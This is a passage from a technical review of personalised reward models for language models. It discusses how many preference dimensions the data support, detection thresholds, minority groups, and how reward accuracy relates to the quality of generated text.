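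Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion for a model in which the rewards of different items follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise choice probabilities, but that best-of-three choices determine the correlations. Training on best-of-three choices gave a modest gain on real data, where the task was to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On one set of sushi rankings, the model trained this way scored 0.68, against 0.66 for a model without correlations. Matrix completion, which recorded who made each choice, scored 0.67, so recording identities worked about as well as adding a third option.

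Answers to a three-way question can show that two camps exist, but a new user must still answer enough questions to show which camp they belong to. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many pairwise choices from one person can determine their weights if the feature differences span every direction. This requires at least one comparison per feature, and the exact probability of each choice rather than a single answer. A fixed basis lowers the minimum to K comparisons, but only for preferences the basis can express.

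### Responses and embeddings that hide a dimension

A direction's signal variance depends on both the users and the responses. Suppose users' weights on humour have a variance of 1. One language model wrote all the training responses, and their humour scores typically differ by only 0.2. The signal variance is 0.2², or 0.04. With 40 comparisons per user, the threshold is 0.1, so a correct rule leaves humour out. If a later model writes responses whose humour scores typically differ by 2, the signal variance rises to 4, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

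Choosing a larger K to keep humour wouldn't solve this. With forty comparisons between responses that differ so little in humour, the estimate of a user's humour weight has an error variance of 2.5. On the new responses, the expected squared error in the log-odds would then be 10, compared with 4 if humour is left out. The best shrinkage factor would lower it only to 2.9. The developer needs comparisons between responses that differ more in humour.

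One way to get such responses is to prompt a language model for candidates that vary along predefined moral dimensions, as Freedman does when a panel of personal reward models votes on an answer. The same prompts could produce training pairs, but these would cover only the dimensions that somebody had thought of. Freedman also updates the system over time by giving new participants a subset of the original questions and fitting new weights to the old basis. If a new kind of disagreement emerges, the old questions may not elicit it.

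A selection rule can also miss a dimension on which the users in the dataset barely differ. Lee and colleagues give the example of training a model for preschool children on feedback from college students. If nearly all the students can follow a technical explanation, their need for a simple one hardly varies, and a K chosen from their comparisons may leave out that dimension. Computing weights from age, as LoCo-RLHF does, can't correct this if the students are all about the same age.

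A frozen embedding can similarly weaken a direction. Suppose a taste has a signal variance of 0.5, but a linear function of the embedding captures only 10% of the variation in the relevant scores. The signal variance available to the model is then 0.05, which is again below the threshold for 40 comparisons.

A developer can test for this by writing pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected attribute and training a linear classifier on their embedding differences. If it can't tell which response in a new pair has more of the attribute, the embedding is the problem. Where many users judged the same pairs, the singular values of the label table offer another check, because the table doesn't use the embedding. A strong pattern that no function of the embedding can reproduce is a reason to change the embedding or train its earlier layers. (Without overlap, the table can't show this.)

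### Small groups

Suppose 4% of users reverse the majority's preference on an axis that decides a quarter of response pairs. With a dimension for this reversal, the model correctly predicts 80% of these users' choices on those pairs, and without it only 20%. Dropping the dimension therefore lowers their overall accuracy by 15 percentage points (a quarter of the 60-point difference). Average accuracy across all users falls by only 0.6 points, and it could easily vary by more than that between runs with different random starting values.

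An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4. The reversal then has a signal variance of 0.074, so the rule drops the dimension unless users have more than 54 comparisons each. Dropping it adds 1.77 to the squared error for the minority but only 0.003 for everyone else. Keeping it means estimating an extra weight for every user, which adds 0.1 to the squared error with 40 comparisons each. The average error is lower without the dimension because, for 96% of users, this estimation error is much larger than the error from leaving the dimension out.

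Shrinkage doesn't fully protect the group either. With 40 comparisons, the best shrinkage factor for this direction is 0.42, which moves a minority user's predicted reward difference on these pairs from −1.4 to about +0.1. The model then predicts near-indifference where the user has a clear preference. A prior that allows for separate types of user would suit this population better than a single normal distribution.

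The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each group. If 1,000 users each have ten held-out comparisons and accuracy is about 70%, the standard error is about 0.5 points for the whole population and 2.3 points for the group's 400 comparisons. The average drops by 0.6 points, barely more than its standard error, while the group's accuracy drops by 15 points, more than six times its standard error. The group's score can therefore reveal the missing dimension when the average computed from the same data can't.

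This requires knowing who belongs to the group. Looking at the worst-served individuals instead doesn't work with only ten comparisons per user, because each user's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 14 points. Even if the model served everyone equally well, the 4% of users with the lowest measured accuracy would appear about 31 points below average.

Reweighting gives the group more influence on both the fit and the validation score. The table shows the effect of raising the group's share of the total weight. The effective sample is the number of equally weighted users that would give the same precision for a population average.

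| Group's share of the weight | Signal variance | Comparisons per user needed to keep the dimension | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no reweighting) | 0.07 | 54 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 13 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 8 | 15% |

A share of 20% gives most of the benefit with a moderate increase in the variance of the estimates that everyone shares. At 50%, that variance is 6.5 times as high, because the estimates depend heavily on a few people. The table assumes a known basis, so the dimension would need more data in practice.

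Worst-group selection chooses the K whose lowest group score is highest. It needs no reweighting during fitting, but the choice can depend on noise. If a model predicted 20 groups of this size equally well, the lowest score would on average fall about four points below the groups' true score by chance. A group that answers almost at random could also determine K, even though no model can predict its choices well.

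Using regret instead avoids that second problem, because it compares each group's result with the best achievable for that group. But regret is noisier, since the developer has to estimate each group's best result too. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine language models trained for different types of user. On simulated respondents from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 with their method, compared with 3.18 for a single model trained on everyone and 3.54 for an equal mixture. The smallest country made up 15% of the users, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method protects a group of 4%. The method also protects only the groups that the clustering step finds.

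### Preferences that change with the prompt

A user's weights w_u are the same for every prompt, but someone may want short answers to factual questions and long answers to questions about code. If everyone shares that pattern, a single basis function can represent it, because φ(x, y) depends on the prompt. If people's preferences for length in the two settings are unrelated, the model needs two functions, one that scores length for factual questions and one that scores it for code. Two tastes that vary independently across three kinds of prompt can therefore take six functions, four of them added to account for context.

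A preference is harder to detect when it varies with the kind of prompt. Suppose that a preference for length has a signal variance of 0.15 across three equally common kinds of prompt. If each person's preference is the same for all three, it forms one direction and passes the threshold of 0.1 for 40 comparisons. If the preferences are unrelated, they form three directions with a signal variance of 0.05 each, and the rule drops them all. If the correlation between kinds of prompt is 0.5, the three signal variances are 0.1, 0.025 and 0.025. The rule might then keep each person's average preference for length, but it would lose the differences between kinds of prompt.

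To check whether some of the functions describe particular contexts, a developer can fit each user's weights separately on two kinds of prompt and compare them across many users, allowing for estimation error. The developer can also hold out an entire kind of prompt. If accuracy falls much further on those prompts than on new prompts of a familiar kind, some of the functions are probably specific to certain contexts.

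The weights could also depend on the prompt directly, but using a separate set for each of three kinds of prompt would triple the number of weights to estimate from each user's answers. Two recent methods generate or adapt the criteria instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *P-GenRM* that existing personalised reward models oversimplify preferences that depend on the situation by reducing them to a small, fixed set of principles. Seo and Lee likewise object in *P-Check* to treating a user's context as static, and train a generator that writes a checklist of criteria to guide each reward prediction. These methods may suit preferences that change between prompts, but their success wouldn't show how many dimensions a fixed basis needs.

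### Reward accuracy and generated text

Developers usually want a reward model in order to produce better responses, and a K that predicts choices well may not do that. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested the connection with reward-guided decoding. At each step, a language model proposes its most probable next tokens, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

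log-probability + λ × personal reward,

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. This avoids training a separate language model for each user.

One study compared personalised methods, including LoRe, PReF and PAL, with pooled rewards on Reddit TL;DR, the original PRISM conversations and a new dataset, Pref-LaMP. It measured both reward accuracy and policy accuracy, which is how often the guided score ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. The two were only weakly related. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on Reddit TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. These figures are imprecise because there were few methods to rank and the main PRISM results used only one test comparison for each of 139 users.

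Pref-LaMP gives more direct evidence because it includes text the users wrote themselves. The task is to write a title for a researcher's abstract. In each comparison, the preferred title is the researcher's own and the rejected one comes from a similar paper. Rezk and colleagues trained on 485 users and tested on 126 others, with about 49 comparisons each. They scored generated titles with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real title. The table gives results for the largest language model they tested, which has seven billion parameters.

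| Method | K | Reward accuracy, % | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | – | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, basis and weights trained together | 8 | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, basis and weights trained alternately | 20 | 85.0 | 41.1 |
| PReF, adapted to score single responses | 8 | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| The user's most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled reward was 19 points more accurate than the first version of LoRe, but the two led to equally good titles. Across methods, the rank correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative for all four sizes of language model. Adding past examples to the prompt, which requires no reward model, beat every guided method at this size.

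The experiment doesn't test the choice of K, because Rezk and colleagues didn't vary K within a method. They fixed it at 2 for Reddit TL;DR and at 8 or 20 for the other datasets. The two versions of LoRe differ in K, but also in how they were trained, and the ROUGE-1 score of the version with K = 20 varied widely between random seeds (a standard deviation of 8.4). The lower average score of that version is therefore no evidence that 20 functions are too many.

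The weak link between accuracy and quality may also come from the decoding method. Reward-guided decoding scores unfinished text, but most of these reward models were trained on complete responses. Several very different rewards gave almost identical ROUGE-1 scores, which suggests that the guidance may have changed the titles very little. A good title can also get a low ROUGE-1 score because it shares few words with the author's title.

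*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found a clearer benefit when the reward model only had to choose between complete responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. With N = 64, a factorised personal ranking model chose better responses than four general-purpose reward models on all nine datasets. It beat the best of them by 0.010 to 0.048 in ROUGE-L, a related measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Guiding a single response token by token recovered little of this gain. On seven of the datasets, it scored between best-of-N selection with N = 1 and with N = 4.

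For best-of-N selection, held-out accuracy is therefore a reasonable first guide to K, provided the test pairs resemble the responses the system will choose between. If the reward will guide decoding or training, the developer can use held-out likelihood to narrow the choice to two or three values of K, then compare the text each one produces. A gap of 19 points in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles, so a one-point gain is a poor reason to prefer K = 8 to K = 4.

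The same reward model can't be used to judge that comparison. When Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to score its own guided titles, the pooled reward model scored them above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had risen by only half a point. A separately trained judge may also be unreliable. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to rate personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another. The best judges are the users. If they prefer the responses from one K to those from another 55% of the time, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 400 independent judgements. If they prefer them 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500.

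## How many dimensions real preference data support

Researchers have reported 21 categories of human preference, about 100 useful reward directions, and a single direction that predicts choices as well as a personalised model does. These findings could all be true of the same population because they are counts of different things. The 21 categories are themes in people's reasons, the 100 directions are ways in which responses vary, and the single direction is the only function that still helped when researchers tested which ones improve predictions for individuals. If everyone gave accuracy, clarity and brevity the same relative weights, their reasons would have three themes and the responses might vary in hundreds of directions, but one function would predict everybody's choices. Of the three counts, only the number of functions that improve prediction shows what K should be.

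### Themes in people's reasons

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for the reasons behind 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. They used only English conversations with a single exchange and a clear winner. GPT-4o listed preferences that could explain each choice, which produced 4,469 distinct labels, and then grouped similar labels into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%). Most comparisons had two such preferences.

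The 21 categories contain more than 89% of the 4,469 labels. The abstract describes this as more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the calculation counts distinct labels and ignores who made each choice, so the figure could be just as high if all the raters had identical tastes. The number 21 also depends on the 1% cut-off, since a lower cut-off would keep more of the 230 categories.

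Even if people did weigh the 21 themes differently, a reward model might not need 21 functions. The researchers told GPT-4o to phrase every preference as wanting more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness are separate categories, although one function could cover much of both if its weight can be positive or negative. The conciseness category, however, might need more than one function, because "concise" often refers to short code in conversations about computer science.

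To check the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people and gave each of them 20 comparisons. The raters saw which response somebody else had preferred and chose one or more explanations from six options: GPT-4o's explanation for that comparison, four explanations from other comparisons, and "other reason(s)". They selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. The researchers conclude that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But the test is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that the list is complete, because the raters were explaining strangers' choices with plausible reasons already on the screen. Someone who thought that a response won because it was friendlier might still have ticked "clarity".

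The categories are useful for comparing language models even if people don't differ in their preferences. For example, GPT-4 ranked first overall in this dataset but third in comparisons decided by conciseness, where GPT-3.5 ranked first.

### Directions in the responses

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extract reward functions from about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and others by GPT models, without using the labellers' identities. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's to get z. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which z varies most, and treat each direction as a reward function. They call the result decomposed reward models, and their main experiments use the 100 strongest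 directions.

The directions PCA finds depend very little on what anyone prefers. PCA works from the average of zzᵀ. Swapping the winner and the loser changes z to −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, so the average is the same whoever wins. If the analyst first subtracts the mean m of z, the labels affect the result only through the term mmᵀ. A direction along which responses differ greatly, such as length, can therefore be a strong component even if everyone is indifferent to it.

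Luo and colleagues offer a justification, which they describe as approximate. They assume that z has mean zero and derive

Σw = (2λ/c)w

for the best reward direction w, where Σ is the covariance matrix of z, λ is the strength of a penalty and c is a constant. This would make w a principal component. But c comes from the approximation 1 − σ(x) ≈ 1/2 − x/4, where σ is the logistic function, so it equals −1/4. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. The derivation has removed the mean, which is what shows which way people lean. When Eldagla and colleagues used the mean alone as a reward direction on Community Alignment, it predicted 63.8% of held-out choices, about the same as the pretrained reward model.

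The components can still be useful in combination. In one test, each "user" was a benchmark category, such as humour or scientific rigour. The method used five comparisons from the category and gave more weight to the components that predicted them best. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the remaining comparisons, with embeddings from two reward models.

| | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
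| One reward for all categories | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| 100 random directions (uniform) | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| 100 random directions (Gaussian) | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| 100 principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

With the Gemma embedding, one set of random directions produced almost three quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from adapting to the category rather than from the particular directions. The categories differ by design, so the experiment can't measure how many such differences exist between people.

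Luo and colleagues found that performance stopped improving at about 100 directions, but this isn't comparable with K = 100 in LoRe or PReF. A fixed formula calculates the 100 weights from each direction's own prediction error, so five comparisons can be enough. With only three comparisons, fewer directions sometimes worked better.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show how little the themes and the strongest directions overlap. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, condensed the reasons into named dimensions, and found the direction in an embedding that best matched each one. For language-model responses, 15 dimensions such as conciseness, structure and emotional resonance covered only 6% of the variation between responses in that embedding, while the 15 strongest principal components covered about 43% by their figures.

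### Removing the personal terms

RBD uses data that identify each user and keeps the personal weights δ_u separate from the shared weights w̄. Eldagla and colleagues could therefore fit the full model, set every δ_u to zero, and predict everyone's choices from the shared direction Vw̄. On 200 Community Alignment users, removing the personal weights changed held-out accuracy by only −0.0007 ± 0.0019, pooled over all values of K and five random seeds.

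The result for K = 1 is less informative than it looks. With K = 1, a personal term can change a predicted winner only by reversing the user's whole reward, which happened in 13 of 1,000 user fits. From K = 5 upwards, personal terms can also reorder responses without reversing the whole reward, but they still didn't improve the predictions.

A shortage of data per user doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Eldagla and colleagues repeated the test on the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, and again found no benefit. In their test on 60 new users, personal terms fitted to between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat the shared direction either. That direction, fitted to 140 other people, was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model on the new users, almost the same as its lead on the users it was fitted to.

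On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's held-out choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

Setting δ_u to zero after fitting doesn't show whether the personal terms helped during fitting. On one split of Community Alignment, RBD's shared direction predicted 70.5% of choices, while a single direction fitted directly to the pooled comparisons predicted 64.9%. The personal terms may have absorbed individual quirks that would otherwise have distorted the shared direction, but RBD's penalties are at least as likely to explain the gap. Refitting RBD with the same penalties and every δ_u fixed at zero would distinguish between these explanations.

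Different fitted vectors can represent nearly the same preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues split 941 users into two halves and fitted each separately, the two shared directions had a cosine of only 0.37. But the scores they produced had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction (67.0% against 67.2%). A researcher who counted distinct vectors could therefore find several dimensions in a population where one is enough.

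### From "not found" to "not there"

A method that can't detect personal preferences would also give these results, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls. On their synthetic personas, a persona's own direction was more accurate than another persona's by 0.40 on average over four seeds.

The other control used real PRISM embeddings, but with the component along a direction r removed from every embedding difference and replaced with a planted signal. One group of users preferred +r and the other −r, and each user had 15 comparisons. The results for a random r were as follows.

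| | No planted signal | Planted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the fitted model | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Each user's own direction | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| One direction for everyone | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave almost the same figures. RBD can therefore recover some personal preferences from as little data as PRISM provides, so a fault in the method is unlikely to explain the null result.

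But the planted signal was very strong. In a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the typical component of a difference along a random direction is 1/64 of the difference's length. The weaker of the two planted signals was half the median length, or about 32 times that typical component. Eldagla and colleagues tested no signal strengths between that and zero, so the weakest preference that RBD can detect in PRISM is unknown. The synthetic personas were also easier to predict than people, because their choices had no noise or close calls.

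Both controls also placed the preference in the embedding, so they test whether RBD finds a linear direction that the embedding contains, but not whether the embedding contains what people disagree about. A more demanding control would start with text. Researchers could write responses that differ in humour, assign each simulated user a mild taste for or against it, add realistic noise to the choices, and then compute the embeddings from the text.

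We can estimate roughly which tastes the data could have revealed. Suppose that the shared direction predicts 67% of choices, and that users also differ along one other direction, which typically moves a choice probability of 0.5 by eight percentage points (a signal variance of 0.1). If reward differences are normally distributed, knowing every user's weight on that direction would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points. A Community Alignment user has about 135 training comparisons, enough for a gain of about 0.7 points if the basis is known, which is well above the variation of 0.19 points between fits. With 15 comparisons per user, as in the PRISM control, the expected gain is about 0.3 points, which would be hard to tell from zero.

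The Community Alignment result is therefore moderately strong evidence against personal tastes of this size, and the PRISM result is weak evidence against them. Even the Community Alignment conclusion holds only if 200 users are enough to learn the direction. They are too few by the raw parameter count, which raises the threshold to a signal variance of about 0.64, but that count probably overstates the difficulty.

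PRISM also has a median of only 15 held-out pairs per user, so one person's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A few people could therefore benefit substantially without anyone being able to identify them. The average is less affected because it rests on 15,754 pairs.

All of these fits used one backbone, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers trained it to give everyone the same reward. That training may have weakened features on which people disagree. This is less likely for obvious attributes, because Luo and colleagues recovered humour and creativity well from reward-model embeddings, although they didn't test Skywork. A linear reward could still miss a preference that depends on combinations of features, and a user with opposite tastes for two kinds of prompt might appear to have none. Eldagla and colleagues write that their null results concern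 what RBD can recover with the chosen representation, model and data, not whether individual preferences exist.

### Real and simulated users

Other researchers do report gains from personal dimensions, but the size of the gain depends heavily on where the choices came from. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a single model for everyone and of the personalised method in each study.

| Data | Source of the choices | Pooled | Personal | Study |
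|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries labelled by length | A rule, with two groups of users | 55.4 | 91.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Synthetic personas | Mixtures of ten concept directions | 52.2 | 91.1 | Eldagla and colleagues |
| PersonalLLM, "very diverse" | Mixtures of ten reward models | 90.4 | 95.3 | Lee and colleagues |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 human annotators | 60.9 | 62.9 | Lee and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,246 human participants | 60.1 | 61.8 | Lee and colleagues |
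| Community Alignment | 200 human annotators | 67 | 67 | Eldagla and colleagues |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles written by researchers | 85.0 | 85.0 | Rezk and colleagues |

(The first row is for unseen users, who supplied ten comparisons each. For Community Alignment, "pooled" means RBD's shared direction. For Pref-LaMP, the personal figure is for the more accurate version of LoRe.)

Personalisation raised accuracy by 5 to 39 points in simulated populations, and by at most two in the human data. Noise in people's choices accounts for part of the difference. If two equal camps hold opposite preferences and always follow them, personal rewards raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. If each camp prefers its response by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, its members choose that response only 73% of the time, so even perfect personal rewards reach 73% accuracy. Real disagreements therefore produce smaller gains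 than simulated ones, but a gain near zero still means that the model captured few useful differences between people.

The designers of a simulated population choose its dimensions. The length-labelled summaries, for example, have one signed dimension, length. The gain over a pooled reward also depends on the design. When Lee and colleagues made PersonalLLM users more alike but kept the same ten reward models, VRF's gain fell from 4.9 points to 1.9.

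PReF's evidence for six dimensions also comes from GPT-4o's simulated choices. Nobody set that number directly, but it depends on which parts of a participant's profile GPT-4o turned into preferences. The real participants may have had tastes that weren't in their profiles, or may not have chosen according to the tastes that were.

The clearest gain on human data is VRF's 1.7 points on PRISM, which is larger than the variation between seeds. In the same experiment, the pooled reward scored 60.1%, LoRe 60.0% and PAL 60.8%, so shared functions with personal weights alone weren't enough to produce VRF's gain. The experiment did not reproduce LoRe's much larger published gain on PRISM, which the formatting leak puts in doubt.

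It isn't clear how much of VRF's advantage comes from learning individual preferences. Its lead over PAL, the next-best method for new users, was largest (1.9 points) when each new user had supplied only one comparison. One comparison reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from starting new users at a good average. VRF also uses a different loss from the pooled model, which could account for some of its advantage over that model. Giving each user another user's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did with RBD's directions, would measure more directly how much personalization contributes.

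We can't infer the number of human tastes from VRF's best values of K either. The best K was 8 for Reddit TL;DR, although only 20 annotators supplied data for fitting the basis. It was 12 for PRISM and 8 for PersonalLLM. If K measured the diversity of preferences, PRISM would be more diverse than PersonalLLM, whose population was designed to be "very diverse", yet personalisation helped far less on PRISM.

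Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. With the same training data, PAL was about 2 points more accurate than PickScore, a model with one reward for everyone. The two models differ in size, design and personalisation, so the gain can't be credited to personal weights alone. Chen and colleagues note that existing preference datasets, including Reddit TL;DR, were collected using strict rubrics. Annotators who follow the same instructions will disagree less than people choosing for themselves, which may be one reason the gains on human data are so small.

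Wojtowicz and colleagues asked 450 participants to choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 to choose between films, with 20 choices each. For participants who gave no further feedback, the researchers fitted a separate reward to each person's choices, using either ten named dimensions or ten random directions. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, and matched or beat ten principal components.

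These gains on human data are large, but they measure how much a good basis helps rather than how many ways people differ. Each participant's reward had to be learned from about 19 choices, so a basis that left out irrelevant features would have helped even if all the participants had wanted the same things. The researchers didn't compare their results with a single reward fitted to everyone's choices, and they fixed the number of dimensions at ten without testing other values.

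The film experiment also let some participants confirm or delete the model's inferences about them, such as a liking for emotional depth. They clearly preferred the corrected profiles, but using the corrections lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People can recognise themselves in a list of named dimensions even when the list doesn't help predict their choices.
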